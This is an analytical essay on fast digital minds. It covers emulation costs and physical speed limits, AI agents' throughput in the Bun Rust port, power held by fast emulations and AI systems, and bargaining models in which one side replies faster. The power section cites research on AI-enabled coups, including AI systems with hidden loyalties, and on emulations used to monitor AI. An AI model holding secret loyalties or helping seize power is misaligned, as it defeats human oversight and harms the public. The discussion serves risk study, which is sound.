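Memory limits how little a slow emulation can cost, because even a very slow one must store its mental state. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects cost to stay proportional to speed down to at least a millionth of human speed. If processing at human speed costs *k* a year and memory costs *m*, an emulation running at *s* times human speed costs about *ks* + *m* a year. If the two parts are equal at a millionth of human speed, slowing the emulation another thousandfold saves only about half the total. At *s* = 1,000, memory is a negligible part of the cost, and each subjective year costs about as much as it would at human speed. The emulation experiences a thousand subjective years per calendar year, so its yearly cost is about a thousand times higher.

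Present hardware doesn't have such a low floor. In the Fudan simulation, each graphics processor's memory largely determined how many neurons it could hold, so running the model more slowly would not have saved many processors. Zanichelli and colleagues also name memory and the connections between processors, rather than raw processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for mammalian brains. Hanson's floor therefore depends on cheaper storage, which a very slow emulation might be able to use because it would need its data less often. The connections could also limit fast emulations, because doubling the number of processors won't double a mind's speed if they spend more time waiting for one another's signals.

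### Physical limits on fast minds

Sandberg estimates that current computers are about five orders of magnitude below the physical limit on computing speed. That limit is about a million billion transitions a second, above which the energy of switching would break the chemical bonds in the material. Communication has much less room to improve, because radio signals already travel at nearly the speed of light and signals in optical fibre at about 70% of it.

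The speed of light limits the size of a fast mind's computer, because light travels only about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. If every part of an emulation had to exchange signals once per millisecond of brain time, then at a speedup of *s* = 1,000,000 the parts would have one nanosecond for each exchange, and the machine could be no more than 30 centimetres across. Distant regions of a real brain can take ten milliseconds or more to signal each other, so a machine with a careful layout might be a few metres across. A hall full of graphics processors would still be too large to run a mind at that speed, however powerful the processors were.

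Signal delay also limits how far apart fast minds can be and still hold a conversation. Hanson suggests that minds can meet comfortably in virtual reality if the delay is shorter than their reaction time. For a subjective tenth of a second, that is 0.1/*s* seconds of calendar time, and the signal has to go there and back. With *c* as the speed of light, the greatest distance is

*d* = *c* × 0.1 / (2*s*).

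At *s* = 1,000, the round trip can take at most 0.1 milliseconds. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so the two minds must be within 15 kilometres of each other.

| Speedup (*s*) | Greatest distance for conversation | Subjective signal delay between London and New York, there and back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 km | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | 1,500 km | 0.4 seconds |
| 1,000 | 15 km | 37 seconds |
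| 1,000,000 | 15 m | about 10 hours |

Optical fibre would reduce these distances by about 30%. A group of minds at *s* = 1,000 could hold a meeting from anywhere in a medium-sized city, while at a million they would have to share a building. Colleagues on another continent could send them written messages but could not take part in a discussion. The delay mainly limits how many fast minds can act together over a wide area without slowing down. It does not protect humans dealing with a fast mind, because a person in New York would not notice the delay from London.

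Fast sensing faces a different problem because light and sound arrive at a fixed rate. Sandberg notes that a sensor sampling *f* times a second gets only 1/*f* of each second's energy in each sample. Suppose a camera collects 10,000 photons per frame at human speed. Their random arrival produces noise of about 1%, since the noise is roughly one divided by the square root of the number collected. At *s* = 1,000, with a thousand times as many frames per second, each frame gets ten photons and the noise rises to about 32%. The mind could average a thousand frames to recover the original picture, but it would then see the world at human speed. Brighter lights and more sensitive detectors would reduce the noise.

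Actuators, the motors and other parts that carry out a mind's commands, are slower still. Sandberg says the wait for a response includes the time a signal takes to cross the machine and return, plus the time the machine takes to move, and both grow with the machine's size. If a robot arm takes half a second to swing, a mind at *s* = 1,000 waits more than eight subjective minutes. Hanson suggests a smaller body, and calculates that a mind at that speed would find one about a millimetre tall natural to control, although winds would seem much stronger to it. A body that small could move its hands very quickly, but the mind would need a larger, slower machine to lift a brick.

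### How fast AI systems read and write

People usually measure the speed of AI systems in tokens per second. Tokens are the pieces of text that language models read and write, and they average about three-quarters of an English word. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an independent analysis of a large programming project from May 2026, estimates that Anthropic's model wrote about 150 tokens a second. It also gives a time of nine seconds for 430 tokens, which would be about 48 a second. Neither figure is a direct measurement, so the table uses 50 and 150 as rough bounds, along with typical rates for an adult.

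| Human activity | Typical human rate | Multiple at 50 tokens a second | Multiple at 150 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent reading | 240 words a minute | 9 | 28 |
| Speaking | 150 words a minute | 15 | 45 |
| Typing | 40 words a minute | 56 | 169 |

On these figures, no one can read a model's output as fast as the model writes it. Some companies build specialised chips to generate text faster. At 1,500 tokens a second, the multiples in the last column would be ten times larger, and an hour of model output would take a reader more than eleven days without sleep. Providers can also trade speed against cost on the same hardware. If they process many users' requests together, they get more tokens from each chip, but each user waits longer.

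A model's token rate, like a person's typing speed, is a poor measure of thinking. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. At 150 tokens a second, 30,000 tokens of reasoning take over three minutes, and a human expert might have replied sooner. The number of tokens a task needs matters as much as the rate, and so does how long the model waits for other programs.

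### The Bun port

A programming project from May 2026 shows how much an AI's token rate can differ from the rate at which it finishes work. Bun is a program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents certain memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that AI agents translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days and that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner is not a neutral source, because Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, and he used a pre-release Anthropic model. The one-year figure is his own guess, but the public record of changes and test results supports the 11 days.

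The agents finished about 33 times sooner than Sumner's imaginary team, but that does not mean each agent was a mind with *s* = 33. Sumner ran about 50 workflows, each a repeating cycle of writing, reviewing and fixing, with up to four running at once and 16 agents in each. If all 64 agents had run around the clock for 11 days, they would have worked about 17,000 hours. Three engineers work about 6,000 hours in a year. By this count, an agent achieved about a third as much per hour as an engineer. The true fraction is probably higher, since 64 was the peak number of agents and two agents reviewed each piece of work, which a small human team might not have done. Even so, most of the gain came from running many agents around the clock.

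The token counts support the same conclusion. The agents wrote 690 million tokens, or about 730 a second in total and only 11 a second for each of the 64 agents, well below the model's maximum writing speed. They spent the rest of their time reading, waiting for the computer's disk, running tests or idle. A single agent writing 150 tokens a second without a pause would have taken 53 days to produce the same text. Extra agents raised the throughput because Bun's code was in 1,448 files that different agents could translate at the same time.

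*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* found that the agents typically saved a change every nine seconds, but this was the combined rate of several dozen agents working on the same project. With 64 at work, each agent would have saved a change about every ten minutes. The paper attributes the nine-second interval to the time the model needs to write a change, but the group's rate is little guide to the latency of any one agent.

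The steps that had to happen in order took up most of the 11 days. On 4 May, the first day of translation, the agents added about 796,000 lines; the finished change contained about a million. "Absolutely none of it worked yet," Sumner writes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the writing stage at about two days, followed by about 12 hours of fixing errors found by the compiler, which turns source code into a program that a computer can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Sumner counted about 16,000 of these errors. The agents then had to get the program to start, pass its tests on one machine, and pass them on six combinations of operating system and processor. It first passed on all six together on 14 May. If the model had written the first draft instantly, the port would still have taken about nine days.

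The time needed to check the work also influenced how Sumner organised it. According to Anthropic's own account of the project (2026), he kept the compiler out of the writing stage because each run took minutes. Mike Krieger, another Anthropic employee, moved a different program from Python to TypeScript, where a check takes seconds, and let agents run it after every piece of work. His agents produced 165,000 lines over a weekend. The move also cut the program's build time from about eight minutes to two seconds. In this small case, the agents removed a delay that would have slowed their later work, though Krieger had to choose the project.

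After the port passed the tests, users and developers found 19 faults that it had introduced. The new version entered everyday use in one of Anthropic's products on 17 June, about five weeks after Sumner accepted the code. He could not have read all of it in the time available, since a million lines at two seconds a line would take one person about 14 working weeks. He compared parts of the old and new code himself and left the line-by-line review to other agents. When he saw a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions that had produced it.

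## Fast emulations and fast AI systems compared as holders of power

Most of the detailed predictions about societies of fast minds concern emulations, but the fast minds people have built so far are AI systems. Some of the predictions are based on calculations about delay and coordination, which apply to any mind. Others are based on human psychology, which an emulation would inherit and an AI system might not.

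### Who would run fast in Hanson's economy

Hanson treats speed as something employers buy. The cost of running an emulation rises roughly in proportion to its speed, so employers would pay for more speed only if they gained from having the thinking done sooner or by a single mind. They would gain in a race, for example. Hanson expects an economy of emulations to double every few weeks, perhaps 17 times during a one-year project, so whoever needed the result would pay heavily to have it earlier. Negotiators would also run fast, because each side gains privately from out-thinking the other. Emulations that often talked with humans would stay near human speed, and those that controlled machinery would need to react only about as fast as the machinery could move.

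Easier coordination is another reason to pay for speed. When two tasks have to fit together, an employer can use two emulations that confer, or one that runs twice as fast and does both. The single emulation is probably less skilled at each task and loses time switching between them, but it doesn't have to explain the work to a colleague. Hanson thinks the single emulation would often be the better choice for management and for large designs, such as complex software.

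One of Hanson's examples is a firm of 256 workers in which every manager supervises four people. The firm needs 64 team leaders and, above them, 16 managers, then four, then one. A boss running 21 times faster than the workers could replace the top 21 managers at about the same computing cost. In an eight-hour day the boss would have 168 subjective hours, or more than two and a half for each team leader. Hanson suggests that in a big organisation one very fast emulation might fill the top thousand management posts or more. Managers who reported to it would speed up temporarily for their meetings.

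Fast emulations would tend to be rich, since their time would be worth more and they would have some choice in how to use it. A boss who did the work of a thousand managers could afford to own much of the firm. Minds that work together need similar speeds to converse, so Hanson expects speeds to gather in clumps about a factor of eight apart, and the clumps to become social classes. Faster minds would have higher status because they would be richer, win more arguments and hold the important posts. (They would still show off by talking cleverly rather than quickly, because anyone can buy speed.)

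Hanson also predicts that when two emulations of different speeds meet, the slower one will be easier to read. A mind running eight times faster than its companion has eight subjective seconds to control its expression for every second the companion experiences. He also expects this because people value openness in those who work inside a group and toughness in those who deal with outsiders, and fast minds would tend to take the outside roles. Firms might expect subordinates to give the boss direct access to their emotional expressions, while the boss kept its own hidden.

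Hanson thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible than they are now, partly because a ruler could run faster than everyone else. One vote per emulation would work badly, since anyone who could pay for copies could create more voters. He considers votes weighted by speed feasible, though they would require intrusive monitoring. A biological human, if allowed to vote under that rule, would have a thousandth of the voting weight of an emulation at *s* = 1,000.

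### What these predictions depend on

Hanson assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He also assumes that people can copy emulations cheaply but can't usefully redesign them, so every fast mind keeps a human character. Cheap copying drives wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware, and at such wages a firm that pays for unnecessary management soon loses to its competitors. If governments limited copying or speed, firms could survive with more and slower bosses.

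The boss does not obviously need to be faster than the workers. If cost is proportional to speed, the firm of 256 could instead employ 16 workers, four team leaders and one boss, all at 16 times human speed. They would do the same amount of work for about the same processing cost, but need memory for 21 minds instead of 321. Hanson answers that fast minds must sit close together to converse, which requires expensive central sites, and that most tasks gain little from finishing much sooner. But a mind that seldom talks to distant colleagues could run fast on a cheap site. A firm would therefore need some further reason to keep its workers slower than its boss, such as needing more kinds of skill than 16 minds can hold.

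Age would also limit a fast boss's career. Hanson expects brains to become inflexible with experience, so that an emulation can no longer compete with younger ones within a few subjective centuries. An emulation would live through three centuries in less than four months at *s* = 1,000, and in less than three hours at *s* = 1,000,000, so a very fast ruler would have to keep handing power to younger minds.

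Hanson also assumed that AI research would be less than halfway to human-level abilities when emulations arrived. Human-level AI now looks likely to come first, and Saad (2025) calls progress towards detailed brain emulations modest compared with progress in AI. If capable AI systems do arrive before emulations, they could take the jobs that give Hanson's emulations their wealth and rank.

His argument about coordination would still apply to fast AI systems. An AI manager that reads the reports of 64 teams also removes the firm's need for middle layers of management, if it can consider enough of the material at once. Status matters less, because an AI system might not care about it.

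### Motives, loyalty and drift

An emulation would begin with the motives of the person it copied, probably including ambition, attachment to friends and a fear of death. An AI system's motives come from its training, and it may have no stake of its own in a negotiation unless someone gives it one. Koene (2011), in *Embracing competitive developments*, argues that competition favours thinking entities whose rewards are consistent and directed at survival. If he is right, competition would make emulations and AI systems more alike over time, though not necessarily kinder to slower rivals.

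Loyal AI systems could give their controllers great power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that the leaders of an institution could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone, or that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A human dictator needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. A dictator with a loyal AI workforce would need fewer people, and the workforce's speed would leave opponents less time to organise.

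Emulations might become almost as uniform as AI systems. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes how an organisation could save an emulation's state, test copies of it in staged situations, inspect their software and use only the copies it trusted. It would delete each copy after a short period of work, before experience could change the copy's values, and start a new one from the same saved state. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations that accept such sacrifices for shared aims. A superorganism could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with billions of copies of a single mind.

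He thinks competition would favour superorganisms, for example in war. Suppose a first strike would destroy an enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Self-interested individuals would see this as a disaster, but a superorganism could regard it as no worse than its daily deletions, and rebuild. The same uniformity might also help keep the peace, because rival superorganisms could form joint inspection teams and regularly reset the inspectors so that neither side learned the other's secrets.

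Hanson doubts that emulations would be so uniform. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observes that organisms, firms and nations share values less as they get larger, and that parts of a large system tend to diverge as they adapt to different conditions. He argues that preventing this takes effort, and that property rights, contracts and trade already achieve most of the cooperation Shulman wants. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Hanson adds that there may be no easy way to merge what many copies have learned into one mind, so a superorganism that kept returning to a single version would innovate less.

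That drawback is especially serious for a fast mind, which can build on its extra years of experience only if nobody resets it. An organisation that restored it after every subjective day would keep its loyalties from changing, but would also keep it from learning from one day to the next. Most current AI systems are in a similar position, because they start each task from the same fixed model and remember earlier work only through notes or other stored text. Drift is therefore a smaller problem for them than for a long-lived emulation, though it may grow if developers let models keep learning.

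### Rest, copying and evenness

An AI system does not tire. An emulation would need sleep and leisure, but Hanson suggests running it at very high speed during them. An emulation that rested for 16 subjective hours at *s* = 1,000 would be away for about a minute of real time. Shulman would avoid rest by saving a worker at a moment of peak productivity and using a fresh copy for each short task. He estimates that this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. It would also mean deleting enormous numbers of copies, and an emulation that minded this would have a reason to resist.

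Both kinds of mind are software, so either is easy to copy once hardware is available. But the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 high-end AI chips, which an AI developer could instead use to run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

An emulation's speedup would be the same for every mental task, because the computer speeds up the whole brain. An opponent who had timed it at one task could predict how long it would need for another. An AI system's speed varies much more between tasks, so it may be far too fast for people to watch at one task and slower than they are at the next. The memo estimates that a 2,000-word document costs a few cents from a current model and would take several hours of an emulation's time at $40,000 an hour, but this comparison is a poor guide to how long a model takes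 on unfamiliar work.

### Legal standing and the off switch

A legal system might treat an emulation as the person it copies, as that person's heir, or as the property of whoever paid for the scan. Hanson's rich boss has to own shares, so the law would have to treat it as the person or the heir. AI systems today do not own property or vote, and the wealth their speed produces goes to their owners and users.

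In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider minds whose moral claims to resources and influence might be stronger than any human's. According to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, such minds might turn resources into well-being much more efficiently than people do, and might outnumber people because they could be produced much faster than humans reproduce. Giving each of them the legal rights of a human could leave biological humans a small minority. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) warns against simply applying human norms to minds so different from ours. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticizes even this approach as too anthropomorphic.

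Whoever controls the hardware can slow or halt either kind of mind. Doing this to an AI system might count as maintenance, but halting an emulation against its will might count as imprisonment or killing, so its operator could be able to switch it off without having the right to. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time from theft, but more likely to upset the balance of power between states if attackers can easily steal it. The same reasoning applies to AI systems, since a mind that can run on stolen processors no longer depends on its operator.

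### Fast emulations as a counterweight

Some writers hope that fast emulations could protect biological humans from fast AI systems. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon gives the example of the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before any other country. A project with a similar lead that ran emulations at *s* = 1,000 would give them 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures for AI. She considers emulations a relatively known quantity because they would have human values, although she notes that human values have their own dangers.

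*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a plan to run safety researchers faster instead of trusting an AI system to do their work. The researcher davidad, after whom the plan is named, thought it might produce human emulations before 2040 with unlimited funding. *Digital people could make AI safer* adds that emulations could check an AI system's decisions more cheaply than biological humans can, and could police computer networks at high speed. A world already used to fast criminals might also have better defences by the time more dangerous AI systems appeared.

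These arguments hold only if emulations arrive in time, run fast and stay on humanity's side. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* predicts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, well before emulations. Even with that AI's help, the first human emulation would probably take at least another year, because neurons have to mature in the laboratory and researchers would want to test a mouse emulation first. The paper argues that emulations would be useful mainly if governments agreed to halt AI development in the meantime, and it estimates about a 1% chance that such a halt is politically possible and emulations both arrive and prove useful.

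The memo also puts the top speed of early emulations at about five times human speed, because thousands of chips would have to synchronise after every small step. At that speed, Salamon's four-year lead would amount to 20 subjective years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed hardware estimates, so the figure deserves some caution. Later hardware could be faster, but Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation is safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Early emulations might therefore be safer for everyone else, but they might also be too slow to restrain an AI system.

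Even at *s* = 1,000, bottlenecks would make the 4,000 years less useful than they sound, since the emulations would experience a month of training an experimental AI system as an 83-year wait. Salamon counts slow computers as an advantage because they would give the researchers time to understand each program they tested. This is a fair point about careful study, but slow computers would not help the researchers catch up with a rival whose AI was already running.

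Research on emulation might also speed up development of the AI systems it was supposed to restrain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* accepts that a finished human emulation could be very helpful, but argues that researchers would first produce partial brain models that AI developers could use. If the researchers filled gaps in their knowledge with machine learning, the emulation might also be less human than it seemed. A commenter on the essay replies that some of the work, such as mapping the brain's wiring, could still do more good than harm. According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Koene and Sandberg concluded that emulation research might not help AI much, since it could copy a brain without explaining how the brain works. Salamon nevertheless expects fast emulations to design AI sooner than biological researchers could, unless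 something stopped the research.

The hope that emulations would take humanity's side rests on their human origins. According to the memo, a faulty copy might behave like someone drunk or mentally ill, and even a perfect one would be in circumstances no human has experienced. An emulation that guarded biological humans for one calendar year at *s* = 1,000 would live through a thousand subjective years, mostly in the company of other fast minds. Shulman's resets could preserve the loyalties it was chosen for, but each new copy would then have only its predecessors' notes when facing an AI system that might remember every previous encounter.

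## Bargaining models in which one side answers faster

Fast minds and slower people would often have to bargain. A fast emulation might rent hardware from a human owner, and an AI system might negotiate a supply contract with a firm whose managers need a week to reply. The formal theory of bargaining began with John Nash's work in the early 1950s (Osborne and Rubinstein 1990, *Bargaining and markets*), and its main models have treated time explicitly since the 1980s. Speed changes how long a reply takes and how much a bargainer loses by waiting, and these models include both, although economists built them with human bargainers in mind.

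### The alternating-offers game

The standard model comes from *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982). Two players have a pie to divide and get nothing until they agree. Player 1 proposes a division. If player 2 accepts, the game ends. If player 2 refuses, it makes a counter-offer one round later, and they go on taking turns for as long as they like. Delay makes a share worth less because each player discounts the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, a share that arrives one round later is worth 90% of the same share now.

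A player could threaten to hold out for nearly everything, but the other side should ignore the threat unless the player would really want to carry it out when the time came. Game theorists call a pair of plans that contains no such empty threats a subgame-perfect equilibrium. To find it, let *x* be player 1's share when player 1 makes the offer, and *y* its share when player 2 does. Each proposer offers just enough that the other side gains nothing by refusing. So player 2 gets 1 − *x*, which must equal its discounted share from countering a round later, *d*₂(1 − *y*). In the same way, *y* = *d*₁*x*. Solving the two equations gives

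*x* = (1 − *d*₂) / (1 − *d*₁*d*₂).

If player 1's discount factor is 0.9 and player 2's is 0.8, player 1 gets about 71% of the pie. If they swap factors, player 1 gets about 36%. Two equally patient players with factors of 0.9 split the pie 53 to 47, with the larger share going to whoever makes the first offer.

The survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein 1989) reproduces a short proof by Shaked and Sutton that no other subgame-perfect division exists. The proof shows that the most and the least a player could get in any such equilibrium are equal. The players agree at once. Delay determines the terms only as a threat, because each side knows what the other would lose by waiting.

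### A separate response delay for each side

In Rubinstein's bargaining model, the delay between offers is the same for both players. Modeling a fast mind that bargains with a human requires a separate response delay for each side. The formulas below apply Rubinstein's method to that case. They are derived here rather than taken from a published model, so every step is shown.

Let player *i* have a discount rate *r*ᵢ, so that a gain arriving after a time *t* is worth e^(−*r*ᵢ*t*) of its value now. After refusing an offer, player *i* needs a time *D*ᵢ to make a counter-offer, but accepting takes no time. If player 2 refuses, it therefore loses *D*₂, and if player 1 refuses, it loses *D*₁:

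1 − *x* = e^(−*r*₂*D*₂) (1 − *y*)

*y* = e^(−*r*₁*D*₁) *x*

These have the same form as before, so

*x* = (1 − e^(−*r*₂*D*₂)) / (1 − e^(−*r*₁*D*₁ − *r*₂*D*₂)).

When *a* is small, 1 − e^(−*a*) is very nearly *a*. For short delays, player 1's share is therefore about

*r*₂*D*₂ / (*r*₁*D*₁ + *r*₂*D*₂).

The product *r*ᵢ*D*ᵢ is the fraction of its share that a player loses by refusing one offer. The player who loses less by refusing gets more of the pie. It also no longer matters much who makes the first offer.

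Suppose player 1 is a mind at *s* = 1,000 and player 2 is a human who needs a day to prepare a counter-offer. The fast mind also needs a subjective day, which takes 86 seconds of calendar time. If both sides have the same discount rate per calendar year, perhaps because both act for firms that borrow at the same interest rate, the human loses a thousand times more by refusing an offer than the fast mind does. The fast mind gets 1,000/1,001 of the pie, or 99.9%.

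Now suppose the two sides can exchange offers only at fixed times, like the house seller and buyer in Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000), who can talk only once a day, at 8.30 each morning. The fast mind then gains nothing from being able to answer quickly. If it also dislikes each subjective day of waiting as much as the human dislikes each calendar day, its discount rate per calendar day is a thousand times the human's, and it gets only 0.1%.

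If the fast mind's impatience follows subjective time and it can also reply in 86 seconds, the two effects cancel. Its wait is a thousandth as long, but its impatience per calendar second is a thousand times greater, so *r*₁*D*₁ equals *r*₂*D*₂ and the split is even, as it would be at any other speedup.

### When accepting also takes time

An individual can accept an offer immediately, but a company board or a parliament may need as long to approve an offer as to make a counteroffer. Cramton's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* uses a rule of this kind, in which any response, including acceptance, takes a minimum time that is the same for both sides. If the minimum differs between the sides, the effect of speed reverses.

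Suppose player 1 has made an offer. Player 2 takes *D*₂ to reply whatever it decides, so that time is lost either way and cannot affect its choice. If player 2 accepts, the deal is done. If it counters, it must wait a further *D*₁ for player 1 to accept. The cost of refusing now depends on the other side's delay:

1 − *x* = e^(−*r*₂*D*₁) (1 − *y*)

*y* = e^(−*r*₁*D*₂) *x*

For short delays, player 1's share is about

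*r*₂*D*₁ / (*r*₁*D*₂ + *r*₂*D*₁).

A longer *D*₁ now raises player 1's share. The other side will accept worse terms to avoid waiting while a slow party considers a counter-offer. A fast party lacks this advantage, because the other side loses almost no time by refusing its offers.

| Assumptions | Fast side's share if accepting is instant | Fast side's share if accepting takes as long as countering |
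|---|---|---|
| Same impatience per calendar day, replies speed up with *s* | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Same impatience per subjective day, fixed offer times | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Same impatience per subjective day, replies speed up with *s* | 50% | 0.0001% |

Most real negotiations fall between the two columns. Suppose accepting takes each side a fraction *a* of the time it needs to counter, and both sides are equally impatient per calendar day. The same method gives the fast side a share of ((1 − *a*)*s* + *a*)/(*s* + 1). At *s* = 1,000, that share is about 90% if accepting takes a tenth as long as countering, 50% if accepting takes half as long, and about 10% if accepting takes nine-tenths as long. So a fast negotiator should do well against a shopkeeper who can accept on the spot but badly against a ministry that needs ten signatures for any reply.

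These numbers depend on very small costs. At 5% a year, a day's delay on a $10,000 contract costs the owner of a half share about 68 cents, while an 86-second delay costs less than a tenth of a cent. In the first column, that difference determines who gets nearly $5,000. Binmore and colleagues show that if two players must divide a dollar in whole cents, and a round of waiting costs each of them less than 1% of its share, any division can be an equilibrium. They think this rarely matters, since people usually measure money more finely than impatience. A mind that experiences more than a quarter of an hour in each second might well measure time more finely, which would make the result much less certain.

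### The risk that talks break down

Bargainers may settle because they are impatient or because the talks might break down. Muthoo describes two firms bargaining over the returns from a new technology when an outsider invents a better one, and a corrupt policeman haggling over a bribe when an honest colleague arrives. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) treats time preference and the risk of breakdown as separate incentives to agree, in two models that each have a single equilibrium. Both incentives can operate together when one side answers faster. A breakdown like those in Muthoo's examples happens in calendar time and ends the talks for both sides at the same moment.

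Let λ be the chance of breakdown per unit of calendar time, and suppose that both sides then get nothing. The risk has the same effect as extra impatience, so each *r*ᵢ becomes *r*ᵢ + λ. When accepting is instant, the fast side's share is

(*r*₂ + λ)*D*₂ / ((*r*₁ + λ)*D*₁ + (*r*₂ + λ)*D*₂).

Without a risk of breakdown, the fast mind whose impatience follows subjective time gets an even split. If the human discounts at 5% a year and the risk of breakdown is also 5% a year, the fast mind's share rises to two-thirds. If the risk is 1% a week, its share is about 92%. Its share rises because the risk builds up while the human prepares a reply, and the fast mind's quicker replies add much less. If offers come at fixed times, the risk raises the fast mind's share from 0.1% towards a half but no further, since both sides face the same risk in each interval. When accepting takes as long as countering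 and replies speed up, even a very large risk raises its share only from a millionth to about a thousandth.

The outcome also depends on what each side would have if talks broke down. In Muthoo's example, a seller values her house at £50,000 and a buyer values it at £70,000, so they have a £20,000 gain to divide. If the housing market picked up, they would deal with other people instead, and she would gain £3,000 and he would gain £7,000. They are therefore bargaining over the remaining £10,000. If they split that evenly, the price is £58,000, not the £60,000 they would reach by splitting the whole gain evenly. A fast mind that could find another partner within minutes would have an advantage like the buyer's, if good partners were available.

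An alternative that a side can choose to take works differently. According to a result in the survey by Binmore and colleagues, such an outside option changes the bargain only if it is better than what the side would get by staying. If bargaining would give a player half the pie, an option worth 30% adds nothing, because the other side knows the player would not leave. An option worth 60% raises the player's share to 60%. So a fast mind or a human expecting 0.1% of the pie would gain a great deal from an option worth even 10%.

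### Fixed costs of bargaining

Rubinstein also solved a version in which each round costs player 1 a fixed amount *c*₁ and player 2 a fixed amount *c*₂, however large the pie. Player 1 gets the whole pie if *c*₁ is smaller than *c*₂, and only *c*₂ if *c*₁ is larger. With equal intervals between offers, the side with the higher cost per day therefore gets almost nothing, even if its cost is only a penny higher.

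Hanson estimates that running a mind a thousand times faster costs about a thousand times as much, so a fast mind could easily be the more expensive side. When delays are unequal, though, the players have to compare the cost of one refusal, which is the daily cost multiplied by the wait it causes. Suppose a fast mind costs $5,000 a day to run and takes 86 seconds to counter, while a human team costs $1,000 a day and takes a day. If accepting is instant, each refusal costs the fast side about $5 and the human side $1,000, so the fast side gets everything. If accepting takes as long as countering, refusing costs the fast side $5,000 because it waits an extra day for the humans, but costs the humans only about $1 because they wait an extra 86 seconds, so the fast side gets almost nothing.

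The outcome is extreme because each round of argument pushes the split in the same direction. If the humans would give up $1,000 to avoid a refusal and the fast mind only $5, no division leaves both sides indifferent, so the humans' share keeps falling until it reaches zero. When the two costs are equal, Binmore and colleagues note that many equilibria exist, and if the cost is at most a third of the amount being divided, some involve delay.

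### Slowing down while waiting

A digital mind can slow down or halt while it waits for a reply, but some of the results that go against the fast mind assume that it runs at full speed throughout. Suppose offers come at fixed times, both sides are equally impatient per subjective day, and the fast mind runs at *q* times human speed during the wait. Its share is then 1/(1 + *q*), which is 0.1% at *q* = 1,000, half at human speed, and about 91% at a tenth of human speed. If it halts completely, it experiences no wait and gets nearly the whole pie.

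The human must know that the fast mind can halt itself while it waits, or its threat to wait has no effect. A halted mind still pays interest and rent, and the talks may still break down. If its business loses 5% a year from delay, it will be about as impatient as a human in the same business. An AI system may have no impatience of its own to avoid by halting. If it negotiates for a firm, the firm's discount rate is what matters, and that depends partly on how much capital the firm owns.

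When accepting an offer takes time and the fast mind does it too quickly, halting does not help. It would do better to take a full day over every reply. But once it has a good offer, waiting a day only costs it money, and a human who understands this will not believe that it will wait. The fast mind would have to bind itself, perhaps by sending every acceptance through a human board that meets once a day. This would give it the benefits of slowness, but it would have to give up some control.

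### Silence, repeated offers and deadlines

Rubinstein's players know each other's preferences, but real bargainers often don't, and a delay can then reveal information. Cramton describes a buyer and a seller who each know only what the object is worth to themselves. A buyer with a lot to gain loses more from each day without a deal than one with little to gain, so it won't wait as long for the same price cut. A buyer can therefore stay silent to show that the object is worth little to it. Cramton's model extends one by Admati and Perry in which only the buyer's valuation was private. In Cramton's version, the buyer and seller both start silent, and each grows more pessimistic as the silence continues. The less patient one eventually makes an offer that reveals its valuation. The other either accepts or waits before making a counter-offer, which the first accepts. This is only one of many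 possible equilibria.

In Cramton's model, the time a buyer must stay silent is proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the discount rate. If the minimum reply time is very short, a buyer who stands to gain half as much as one just willing to accept the seller's price must wait (ln 2)/*r*. At a rate of 5% a year that is almost 14 years, so real bargainers must have stronger reasons than interest to settle quickly. A mind at *s* = 1,000 that discounted at 5% per subjective year could send the same signal in about five calendar days. But if the seller suspected that the mind had paused itself, the seller could conclude nothing from the silence. Cramton opens with a 1969 newspaper report of an American general who sat in silence across from a North Korean general for four and a half hours, waiting for him to propose a recess. For a mind at *s* = 1,000, that wait would have lasted more than six subjective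 months.

In Cramton's model, bargainers cannot revise an offer before the other side replies. The theory suggests that being able to make many offers while a human considers one hurts a seller who can't promise to stop. Cramton cites work by Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson in which a seller who does not know the buyer's valuation makes all the offers. As the time between offers shrinks, the price falls almost at once to the lowest the seller would ever accept, or to what the seller would charge the buyer with the lowest valuation, if that is higher. An eager buyer may prefer to pay now if a human seller cuts the price only once a month, but loses nothing by waiting if a fast seller could cut it again within a second, and the seller knows this.

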